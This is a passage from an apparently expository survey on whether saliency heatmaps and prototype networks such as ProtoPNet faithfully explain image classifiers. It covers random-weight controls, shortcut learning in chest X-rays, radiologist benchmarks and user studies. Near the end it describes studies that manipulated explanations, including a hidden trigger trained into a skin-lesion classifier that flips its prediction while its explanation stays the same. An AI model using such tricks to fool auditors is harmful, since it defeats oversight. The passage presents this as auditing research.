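The theorem is a worst-case result. Its proof needs a class of networks rich enough to include functions that bend like *g* near the input. Neural networks easily meet that condition, but the theorem does not show how often training produces such functions, and it would fail for a class limited to straight lines. The theorem about activation maximisation in *Don't trust your eyes* is similar in this respect. The result here also doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete and gives the right answer for both *f* and *g*. It doesn't affect questions that completeness does answer, such as how much removing the copyright tag lowers the score.

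Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the network directly. To find out what happens when *x* rises slightly, one can evaluate both functions at 1.01, which gives 1.01 for *f* and 0.99 for *g*. An image with thousands of pixels requires more evaluations, but no heatmap. However, direct testing requires one to already have a question, and people often turn to heatmaps in the hope of finding one.

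Deliberate deception is a separate problem, since nearly imperceptible changes to an image can manipulate a heatmap.

### Dead salmon and untrained controls

Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to predict social emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, revised November 2026), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues see the same kind of error in research on neural networks, where heatmaps and several other methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

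Their proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should compare a finding with what the same procedure finds in networks where the supposed mechanism cannot exist, such as random networks of the same architecture or networks trained on shuffled labels. If a heatmap method gets some score on the trained network, one can compute that score for *B* random networks as well. When the trained network beats all of them, the *p*-value is

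$$p = \frac{1}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the customary threshold of 0.05. Randomising weights requires no retraining, so the comparison is practical even for large models.

Méloux and colleagues argue that the failures all arise because the available evidence often fits several incompatible explanations equally well. The functions *f* and *g* are a small example. One could object that the failures have separate causes and need better methods rather than statistics. Sixt and colleagues' work supports that view, because they found a specific fault in certain rules and showed how DeepLIFT avoids it. Méloux and colleagues answer that many of the repairs so far have been statistical remedies under other names. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, and studies of what people understand.

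The problem also affects the sparse autoencoders that researchers use to divide polysemantic units. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (ICLR 2026) applied them to language models of various sizes. In many settings, features from random models scored similarly to features from trained ones on interpretability and reconstruction. A high average score therefore doesn't show that the features describe anything the model learned.

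*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of heatmaps for mammograms from November, uses two controls in the spirit of the 2018 tests. If heatmaps perform worse on dense breasts, the gap could come from the images, the classifier or the heatmap method. The first control is a map that involves no classifier at all:

$$\max(0, \; I * g_1 - I * g_8)$$

Here $I * g_1$ is the image blurred at a scale of 1 mm and $I * g_8$ is the image blurred at 8 mm, so the difference marks small spots that stand out from their surroundings. If a heatmap method shows a larger gap than this map, the images alone cannot account for it. For the second control, the auditors replace every learned weight with a random one and make the heatmaps again. Any gap that remains does not depend on what the classifier learned.

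## Chest X-rays: heatmaps compared with radiologists

Radiologists know which part of a chest X-ray shows a disease, so a heatmap seems easy to check. If it highlights the area they would have examined, the network appears to have used the right evidence. Supporters of heatmaps hope that clinicians will make this comparison. According to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, a physician could see whether a network focuses on the same areas as they do or on irrelevant ones. For the same reason, the 2025 study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* used heatmaps alongside a network's abnormality scores for upper-limb X-rays.

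Heatmaps also appeal because they seem to show where disease is without a specialist having to outline it. Outlining takes a lot of time, so networks usually learn from one label per image, such as "pneumothorax". *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) lists uses for heatmaps that range from tuberculosis on chest X-rays to anaemia in photographs of the retina. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review from July 2026, found that explainability dominated the research it covered.

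### Hospital markers and image borders

The best-known early warning about networks that read chest X-rays came mostly from ordinary testing, though heatmaps provided additional evidence. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

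| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana (not used in training) | 0.815 |

The network did better on the mixture than on either hospital's images alone, which suggests that it was using the difference between the hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Consider a program that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one. Given random pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without, it would rank 73% correctly (0.91 × 0.80). Another 25% would be ties, which count half, so its AUC would be about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program.

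They then deliberately varied the rates. With pneumonia in 5% of the training images from each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on the mixture and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the mixture and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, obtained without heatmaps.

The heatmaps were made for a different network, which Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital an image came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Class activation maps on a grid of 7 × 7 cells highlighted the corners, where technicians place a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side. The token stood out only after the researchers had subtracted the average from each map. On average, 36 of the 49 cells were each enough on their own to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. The network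 could therefore have used more of the image than the heatmaps suggest, and removing the tokens would not have solved the problem.

Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error. The researchers later looked through the images and found that the emergency department's scanners stored X-rays with inverted colours and distinctive text.

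Heatmaps contributed more directly in DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Like several published systems, their networks learned from COVID-19 images from one collection and negative images from another. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones came from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the label. On X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance. Simpler networks lost as much, and so did networks tested only on cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

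These tests showed that something was wrong but did not identify the cause. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative networks to make negative images look like positive ones and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and altered the brightness of the borders.

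Both methods only suggested causes, so the researchers edited the X-rays. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image, a position more typical of the positive collection, also raised the odds.

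DeGrave and colleagues also found that testing at other hospitals can miss a shortcut. The patient's position differed between positive and negative images in the Spanish data as well, so a network could rely on position and still do well there. They conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their own study supports combining methods, since the external test revealed a problem, the heatmaps suggested possible shortcuts and the edits confirmed them.

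Some shortcuts have no location for a heatmap to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for one kind of shortcut. If such a network can separate the positive from the negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. In COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset, this method revealed differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images.

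### Radiologists' outlines

Saporta and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. They tested the methods on ten chest X-ray findings, from fluid around the lungs to support devices such as tubes. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and their outlines served as the reference. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings to provide a human benchmark, since radiologists don't agree perfectly with one another.

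The researchers turned each heatmap into an outline by applying a brightness threshold, then calculated its overlap with the reference outline (the shared area divided by the combined area). They also used a more lenient measure, the hit rate, which only requires the heatmap's brightest point to lie inside the reference outline. The two measures can give different results. For one X-ray with fluid around the lung, the overlap was only 0.078, but the brightest point was a hit.

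Grad-CAM on a DenseNet, a common type of convolutional network, generally did best, but its overlap was on average about a quarter lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76% for overlap and 66% for hits. It was also wider for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared several times in one image. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably explains part of this. For two findings, atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), Grad-CAM overlapped better with the reference than the benchmark radiologists did.

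Accurate networks did not always have accurate heatmaps. The network detected support devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the heatmap overlap for these devices was only 0.163. The comparison also favoured the heatmaps in one respect, because it excluded images where the network had missed the finding.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, added a revealing control. They averaged the outlines from all the training and validation images and used this one picture as the "heatmap" for every patient. Their score treats each pixel's brightness as a guess that the pixel belongs to the disease. It rises when the bright pixels are mostly correct and cover most of the disease, with a maximum of 1:

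| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best of eight heatmap methods (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst of eight heatmap methods | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| The same average picture for everyone | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, a variant of integrated gradients that works with whole regions, did significantly better than the average picture. Arun and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to locate a disease train a network to do so.

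A smaller 2025 study on 3D scans, *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, had a worse result. A radiologist rated 150 heatmaps from a 3D version of ResNet. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none accurately marked its core.

### Repeatability and random weights

Arun and colleagues also trained the same type of network twice and compared the two networks' heatmaps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. For pneumothorax, the similarity ranged from 0.18 with SmoothGrad to 0.64 with XRAI. Two networks trained to outline the disease produced outlines with a similarity of 0.98. A doctor could get a very different heatmap after a routine retraining, even if the diagnosis stayed the same. This doesn't prove the heatmaps wrong, because the two networks may have learned to use different evidence, and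 Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the networks' explanations don't have to match.

The third test replaced the learned weights with random ones, as in the 2018 sanity checks. XRAI, the best method for locating disease, failed on both diseases. Grad-CAM passed, but so did guided backpropagation, which had failed in 2018. The threshold for passing may explain the difference. A method passed if its maps from the random and trained networks resembled each other less than the maps of two different patients did. Chest X-rays look alike, so a method that largely redraws the image may pass easily.

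### When a heatmap should disagree with the radiologist

Overlap with an outline does not measure a heatmap's faithfulness, as Draelos and Carin argued with the example of the train and its tracks. The same problem can arise with chest X-rays. Doctors treat pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a tube, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show one. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the condition. It could then miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

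A faithful heatmap of that network would highlight the tube and get a low overlap score. A heatmap that highlighted the upper lungs whatever the network did would score better and hide the fault. Arun and colleagues' average picture also doesn't depend on the network, and it matched or beat most of the real heatmaps.

A low score could therefore be the fault of either the network or the heatmap method, and Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know which. A high score is reassuring only if there is separate evidence that the heatmap is faithful.

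Eduardo Costa da Silva's 2026 study in the journal *Diagnostics* measured both properties on microscope images of lymph nodes. Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026) reports that, of the four methods tested, Grad-CAM++ agreed best with pathologists' annotations, with an overlap of 0.52, while SHAP was the most faithful. The study scored faithfulness by altering parts of the image and measuring the effect on the output, so the score may share the problems of deletion tests. Yesil Science concludes that developers cannot have both properties in one tool, but results from four methods on one benchmark are not enough to show this.

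*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* found a similar split on chest X-rays. When the researchers kept only the regions a heatmap ranked highest and measured the network's prediction, Grad-CAM scored 0.594, lower than a random mask at 0.683. The researchers advise caution about the test because the Grad-CAM maps looked more focused than those of the best-scoring method. Caution may be warranted, but a heatmap's focused appearance is not evidence that its poor score is wrong.

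### Looking for a shortcut nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to suspect a shortcut before they looked at a heatmap, because their networks had failed on the Spanish images and Zech and colleagues had already described the markers. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the user has no such suspicion.

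The researchers planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, which networks used to estimate a child's age, every image from the youngest group carried a hospital tag. Other versions had a striped pattern or a blurred background instead. To confirm that a network relied on the tag, the researchers added it to images the network had not assigned to the youngest group. If more than 85% of these images switched to that group, the network counted as a shortcut network. For a network to count as normal, fewer than 10% of images could switch, for every shortcut and every group.

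Because they knew the shortcut, they also knew the ideal heatmap for a tagged image, which highlights the tag and nothing else. The table gives structural similarities for the hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, compared with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, compared with the same map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
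| Shortcut network compared with normal network, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The heatmaps succeeded in the first row, where they marked the tag. But the value in the second row is nearly as high, although the normal network did not use the tag. Someone who saw a bright tag on a single heatmap could easily conclude that a sound network relied on it. For the blurred background, the heatmaps were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

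The third row represents a user who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert this user. Their numbers don't obviously support this, since three of the four methods scored below 0.4, which is weak similarity on their own scale, and so gave visibly different maps for the two networks. But a user normally has just one network, so they couldn't make this comparison. Even with a second network, a difference of this size would not point to a shortcut, because Arun and colleagues found similarities as low as 0.18 between two networks trained on the same X-rays.

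Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5. Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the shortcut network a median of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only its predictions. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. A warning left both medians unchanged. Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores, which measure the influence of a named concept, rejected it, with a median of 2. The participants judged a dog-breed classifier, not one for X-rays, so the result may not carry over to radiologists.

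*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some post hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation detect them.

### One patient at a time

A researcher auditing a network can compare hundreds of heatmaps and edit the images to test a suspicion, but a doctor with one patient has one heatmap and little time. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explainability methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They recommend thorough validation of the network instead, and caution against requiring explainability for clinical use.

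Their main reason is that a user often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular patient and has to rely on intuition. As in the fox task, a heatmap shows where the evidence lies but not what it is. Even if it highlights a cloudy patch in the lung, the network may have reacted to the scan's contrast there.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that this objection applies mainly to images, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own. If an explanation of a prediction from health records highlights a patient's blood sugar, a doctor can judge whether that makes sense. Their defence of explanations in general is reasonable, but they concede that the objection applies to heatmaps.

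Two of their other replies apply to X-rays. The first is that explanation can complement validation, because clinical trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation that exposes an implausible network could prevent a wasted trial. The second is that doctors who check explanations case by case may notice a recurring fault and report it. The first fits what DeGrave and colleagues did. The second works only if the heatmaps are faithful and false alarms are rare, which the results of Adebayo and colleagues give reason to doubt.

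The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to show explanations to a doctor who is deciding about one patient.

### Clinicians and regulators

There is little direct evidence on whether heatmaps improve clinicians' decisions. Arun and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sayres and others that tested integrated gradients as an aid for grading diabetic eye disease. Clinicians who saw the heatmaps did no better than those who saw only the network's prediction. Clinicians may still like heatmaps. In another study that Arun and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists and optometrists rated guided backpropagation highly.

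*Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* reports that there are few studies of clinical trust compared with studies of explainability. In one study it describes, clinicians could view explanations positively, but the explanations' usefulness depended on clarity, colours and mental effort. The review also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, and advises against treating a heatmap as proof that a network is safe.

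Regulators have asked for transparency, which does not necessarily require heatmaps. Cinà and colleagues cite the transparency requirements in the European AI Act and note that European rules on medical devices already cover user training. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, an article in *Science*, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared many devices built on uninterpretable networks by 2021. The article warns that requiring explanations of such networks would in practice mean requiring post hoc explanations.

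DeGrave and colleagues call for another kind of transparency, routine reporting of where training images came from and how each hospital processed them. In both cases that made X-ray shortcuts famous, this information would have pointed to the problem before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, published in 2025, takes a similar approach by checking images automatically before training. It cites shortcuts as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable networks for COVID-19.

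## ProtoPNet: a network designed to show its reasons

People who distrust post hoc explanations can instead ask for a network that is interpretable by design. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019) made the best-known case for using interpretable models in decisions about parole or medical treatment, for example. Rudin also helped design ProtoPNet, a convolutional network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of birds in its training photographs.

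### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's first argument is that no explanation can match a complicated model everywhere. If one did, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

A simple model can also match another model's predictions without using the same information. US courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists fitted a simple model to its predictions, found that race mattered in the simple model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal record in these data, so the simple model could have relied on race even if COMPAS never used it.

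This argument applies best to methods like LIME, which approximate the network with a simpler model. It is weaker against a gradient map, which is an exact answer to a very narrow question. Rudin's second argument covers heatmaps of all kinds. They show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a Siberian husky, the heatmap for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute", so neither explains the label.

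The third argument is that interpretable models are often nearly as accurate as black-box models. A list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin suggests this is because limited data usually leave room for many different models that are about equally accurate, called the Rashomon set, and a large set probably contains a simple one. But the examples come from tables of meaningful facts, whereas a single pixel has no meaning by itself. Rudin concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images, and that interpretable models can take considerable effort to build. For images, the argument therefore depends heavily on ProtoPNet.

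### From image patches to a score

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, modelled ProtoPNet on the way a birdwatcher might justify an identification, by pointing out that this head looks like the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. They trained it on a standard dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. It classifies a photograph in five steps:

1. The convolutional layers of an ordinary network, such as VGG-16, turn the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 patches. A list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers describes each patch.
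2. The program compares these lists with 2,000 stored lists of the same length, the prototypes. Each species has ten. For every prototype it computes the squared distance *d* to each of the 49 patches.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the largest of the 49 similarities.
5. A linear layer multiplies the 2,000 remaining similarities by weights and adds them up to give a score for each species.

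The formula in the third step is

$$\text{similarity} = \log \frac{d + 1}{d + e}$$

where *e* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With *e* = 0.0001, it gives these values:

| Squared distance | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 9.21 | 2.40 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

The similarity falls steeply at first as distance grows, so only very close matches add much to a species' score. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, one prototype of that species matched the bird's head with a similarity of 6.499, and another matched its wing with 4.392. With weights of 1, these two matches would add 10.89 to the species' score.

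A user sees each prototype as a small picture, next to the part of the new photograph that matched it. To find that part, the program enlarges the grid of 49 similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest 5% of values. The network used these same similarities and weights to classify the photograph, so the explanation is faithful from the similarities onwards. But the layers that produce the lists of numbers are as hard to interpret as those of any other convolutional network.

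### Three stages of training

In the first stage, training adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. The weights of the last layer stay fixed, at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. Training minimises

$$E + \lambda_1 \, \overline{d}_{\text{own}} - \lambda_2 \, \overline{d}_{\text{other}}$$

where *E* is the classification error. For each training photograph, $d_{\text{own}}$ is the smallest squared distance between any of its patches and any prototype of the correct species, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the same for the prototypes of all other species. The bars stand for averages over the photographs. The second term pulls at least one patch of every photograph close to a prototype of the right species, and the third pushes patches away from the wrong ones.

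After this stage the prototypes are still lists of numbers that correspond to no picture. The second stage gives each prototype a picture by replacing it with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species. This is the main difference from feature visualisation, where someone looks for a picture of a unit afterwards.

Chen and colleagues proved that the replacement cannot change a correct and confident prediction if the prototypes move only slightly. But the required confidence is high. With ten prototypes per species, the top score must lead by more than 20 log 2, or about 13.9, while a perfect match with one prototype adds only 9.21.

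The third stage adjusts only the weights of the last layer. A penalty pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a woodpecker".

### Accuracy on birds

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks that had the same convolutional layers. They used photographs cropped to the bird:

| Convolutional layers from | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
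|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

ProtoPNet lost the most accuracy with ResNet-152, where it scored 3.5 percentage points lower than the ordinary version and made almost a fifth more mistakes. With the older VGG networks, ProtoPNet was more accurate than the ordinary version. On a dataset of 196 car models, the two differed by at most 3 points.

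Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy on cropped birds to 84.8%, close to the best published results at the time. The combined model has the same form, but a reader would have to check up to thirty prototypes per species instead of ten. Accuracy was lower on uncropped photographs, where single ProtoPNets reached between 72.7% and 75.7%, three together reached 80.8%, and the best competing network reached 86.5%. These results support Rudin's claim that the loss of accuracy can be small, at least when the classes differ in small, visible parts.

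### Patches that only the network finds similar

The pictures explain a prediction only if the network's similarity scores match people's judgement of which patches look alike. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that the network can score patches as similar when they look different to people, and as different when they look alike.

In their first experiment, they took correctly classified photographs in which ProtoPNet had matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head of the bird. They then altered the pixels to move the match elsewhere, changing each by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. In one case the network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than before, and still identified the species correctly.

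On 200 random photographs, they could move at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5% of cases with a ResNet-18 and in 93.0% with a ResNet-34. Training the networks to resist such changes reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered accuracy by about 20 points. These results show that the network's similarity is only loosely tied to human judgement. They don't measure how often an explanation goes wrong, since few users will face an attacker who designs noise for their photographs.

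The second experiment is more worrying because it needs no attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues picked half of the 200 species at random and saved their photographs as heavily compressed JPEG files, which leaves faint artefacts. They trained ProtoPNets on the mixture and tested them on photographs with and without the same compression:

| Test photographs | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
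| Compressed as in training | 80.2% | 82.1% | 81.1% |
| Not compressed | 44.8% | 46.1% | 49.6% |

The networks had learned a shortcut, much like the hospital differences in the X-ray datasets. Their explanations still showed plausible parts of birds and gave no sign of the compression. Rudin had suggested that an interpretable model would have exposed the shortcuts in hospital X-rays. That may be true of a word printed on the image, but not of a difference in texture that people can barely see. Compressing a random half of the training photographs, whatever their species, largely removed the shortcut, but someone has to suspect the problem before they can apply this fix.

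A prototype therefore has part of the weakness that Rudin sees in heatmaps. It shows which part of the image the network used and what the network compared it with, but not whether two wings match in colour, shape or image compression.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, took this further with ProtoViT, a successor of ProtoPNet built on a vision transformer. They replaced the prototypes of a bird classifier with patches from photographs of cars, choosing the patches that the network represented most similarly to the original prototypes. The classifier still named bird species with 85% accuracy, but its explanations now compared birds with cars. This fault is obvious, but it would be harder to notice if the substitutes were small patches of something more like a bird.

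They also trained a hidden trigger into PIP-Net, another prototype network, which classified skin lesions. The trigger changed the prediction from benign to malignant but left the explanation unchanged. PIP-Net's designers had added a training step to stop the network from treating prototypes as similar when they look different to people, but this step did not prevent the manipulation. Both manipulations require access to the model or its training. They give auditors reason to doubt the built-in explanations of a network that someone else has trained, as manipulated feature visualisations had already done for post hoc methods.

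### The box around the match

Another problem with the boxes is that pixels outside them can affect the match, because each cell of the 7 × 7 grid has a large receptive field, which may cover the whole photograph. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They took the strongest match in each photograph and searched for small changes outside its box that would weaken it. For ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34, the similarity fell by 23.7% on average, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. With VGG-16, whose receptive fields are narrower, the similarity fell by only 7.0%.

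To fix this, Sacha and colleagues also covered random rectangles in the training photographs and penalised the network if a match changed when everything outside the box was hidden. The fall in similarity shrank from 23.7% to 1.7%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed at 76.5%, but computing the penalty lengthened training by about 40%. The problem therefore comes largely from training and is not inherent to prototypes, though a user of an existing ProtoPNet still has the original boxes.

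Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, kept the networks but replaced their pictures with heatmaps of the similarity for each match, computed with SmoothGrad or a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to prototypes. They then deleted the pixels each method ranked highest, up to 2% of the photograph. The similarity fell faster with both methods than with the network's built-in enlargement, so the post hoc heatmaps were more faithful.

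The difference was large for ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. In the built-in pictures, 35.4% of its prototypes showed background instead of a bird. With relevance propagation the figure was 0.5%, a single prototype. The network had been relying on the birds, but its built-in pictures made it seem biased towards the background. For ProtoPNet the figures were 2.0% and 1.3%, probably because it had trained on cropped photographs with little background. A network designed to avoid post hoc explanation therefore needed one to show which pixels its prototypes stood for, and the user has to trust that heatmap too.

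### HIVE: the same test for prototypes and heatmaps

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether the explanations help people. They recruited 950 participants online, 50 for each of 19 studies, and compared Grad-CAM with three networks that are interpretable by design: ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet. BagNet scores small regions of an image separately, adds up the scores for each class and predicts the class with the highest total. A heatmap of the regional scores therefore shows the network's actual calculation.

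In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the one they thought was right, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. They saw no species names, so that they couldn't rely on what they knew about birds. The last row covers only photographs that the network had classified correctly:

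| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed a correct prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Believed a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Chose the right species out of four | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method, though they did so least often with ProtoPNet. Grad-CAM was clearly the most helpful for choosing between species, but on photographs that the network had misclassified, participants using it chose the right species only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

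The BagNet results are the clearest evidence that a faithful explanation can still be hard to use. To tell which species BagNet had predicted, participants only had to find the heatmap with the most red. Even when the prediction was correct, they chose the right heatmap only 50.4% of the time, because the heatmaps for the leading candidate species looked similar.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to the part of the photograph it matched. The ratings were not significantly related to ProtoPNet's similarity scores, and their correlation with ProtoTree's was only 0.06. These results confirm the gap that Hoffmann and colleagues had produced with noise and compression.

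*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity values and sorted the prototypes by class, which is not how such networks reach a decision. The objection is partly justified, since Kim and colleagues did simplify the explanations after the full versions overwhelmed people in pilot studies. With ProtoTree, for example, participants saw the network's earlier decisions and had to make only the last two themselves. But if a complete explanation is too long for people to follow, the network is less interpretable in practice than its design suggests.

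Participants still wanted explanations. On average, they would have switched to a network without explanations only if it were 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. ProtoPNet loses at most 3.5 points, which is less than either figure. But the same people believed many wrong predictions, so their preference is weak evidence that the explanations were worth the lost accuracy.

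### Removing a bad prototype

ProtoPNet's designers have concentrated on a different advantage: a person who finds a bad prototype can have it removed. Removal used to take days of retraining, with no guarantee of success. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) reduced this to seconds in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*. Their team includes Rudin and two other designers of the original network.

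Their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the convolutional layers and the prototypes fixed and varies only the weights *w* of the last layer. Near the best weights *w*\*, the error on the training data is approximately

$$\ell(w) \approx \ell(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2} (w - w^*)^{\top} H (w - w^*)$$

where the table *H* records how steeply the error rises in each direction. All the weights whose error stays below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid around *w*\*, which is a small part of the Rashomon set. Removing a prototype means looking for a point in the ellipsoid where its weight is zero. If there is none, the program reports that the network can't do without that prototype.

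Suppose two prototypes each have a best weight of 1, and *H* has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Setting the first weight to 0 and leaving the second unchanged raises the error by 1. If the second weight is also raised to 1.5, the error rises by only 0.75, because the second prototype partly compensates for the loss of the first. In a real example, removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another.

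The full table *H* would be enormous for 2,000 prototypes and 200 species. Donnelly and colleagues let each prototype count only for its own species, which cuts memory use 40,000-fold. They tested 18 combinations of datasets and convolutional layers, and computing the set took less than 20 minutes each time. Removing up to 100 random prototypes with Proto-RSet preserved test accuracy. Deleting the prototypes and refitting the remaining weights did too, so the main gains are speed and the warning when a prototype is indispensable. In a user study, people used Proto-RSet to correct a bias that the researchers had planted in a bird classifier.

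This is an advantage over a heatmap, which can reveal a shortcut but offers no direct way to remove it. But it works only for faults that people can see in a prototype's picture, so it would not have helped with the JPEG artefacts.

A single prototype can also combine several features, as polysemantic units do. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a method that uses feedback from users to split such prototypes. On computer-generated birds, it split one inconsistent prototype into one for a red wing with a leg and another for a leg alone.

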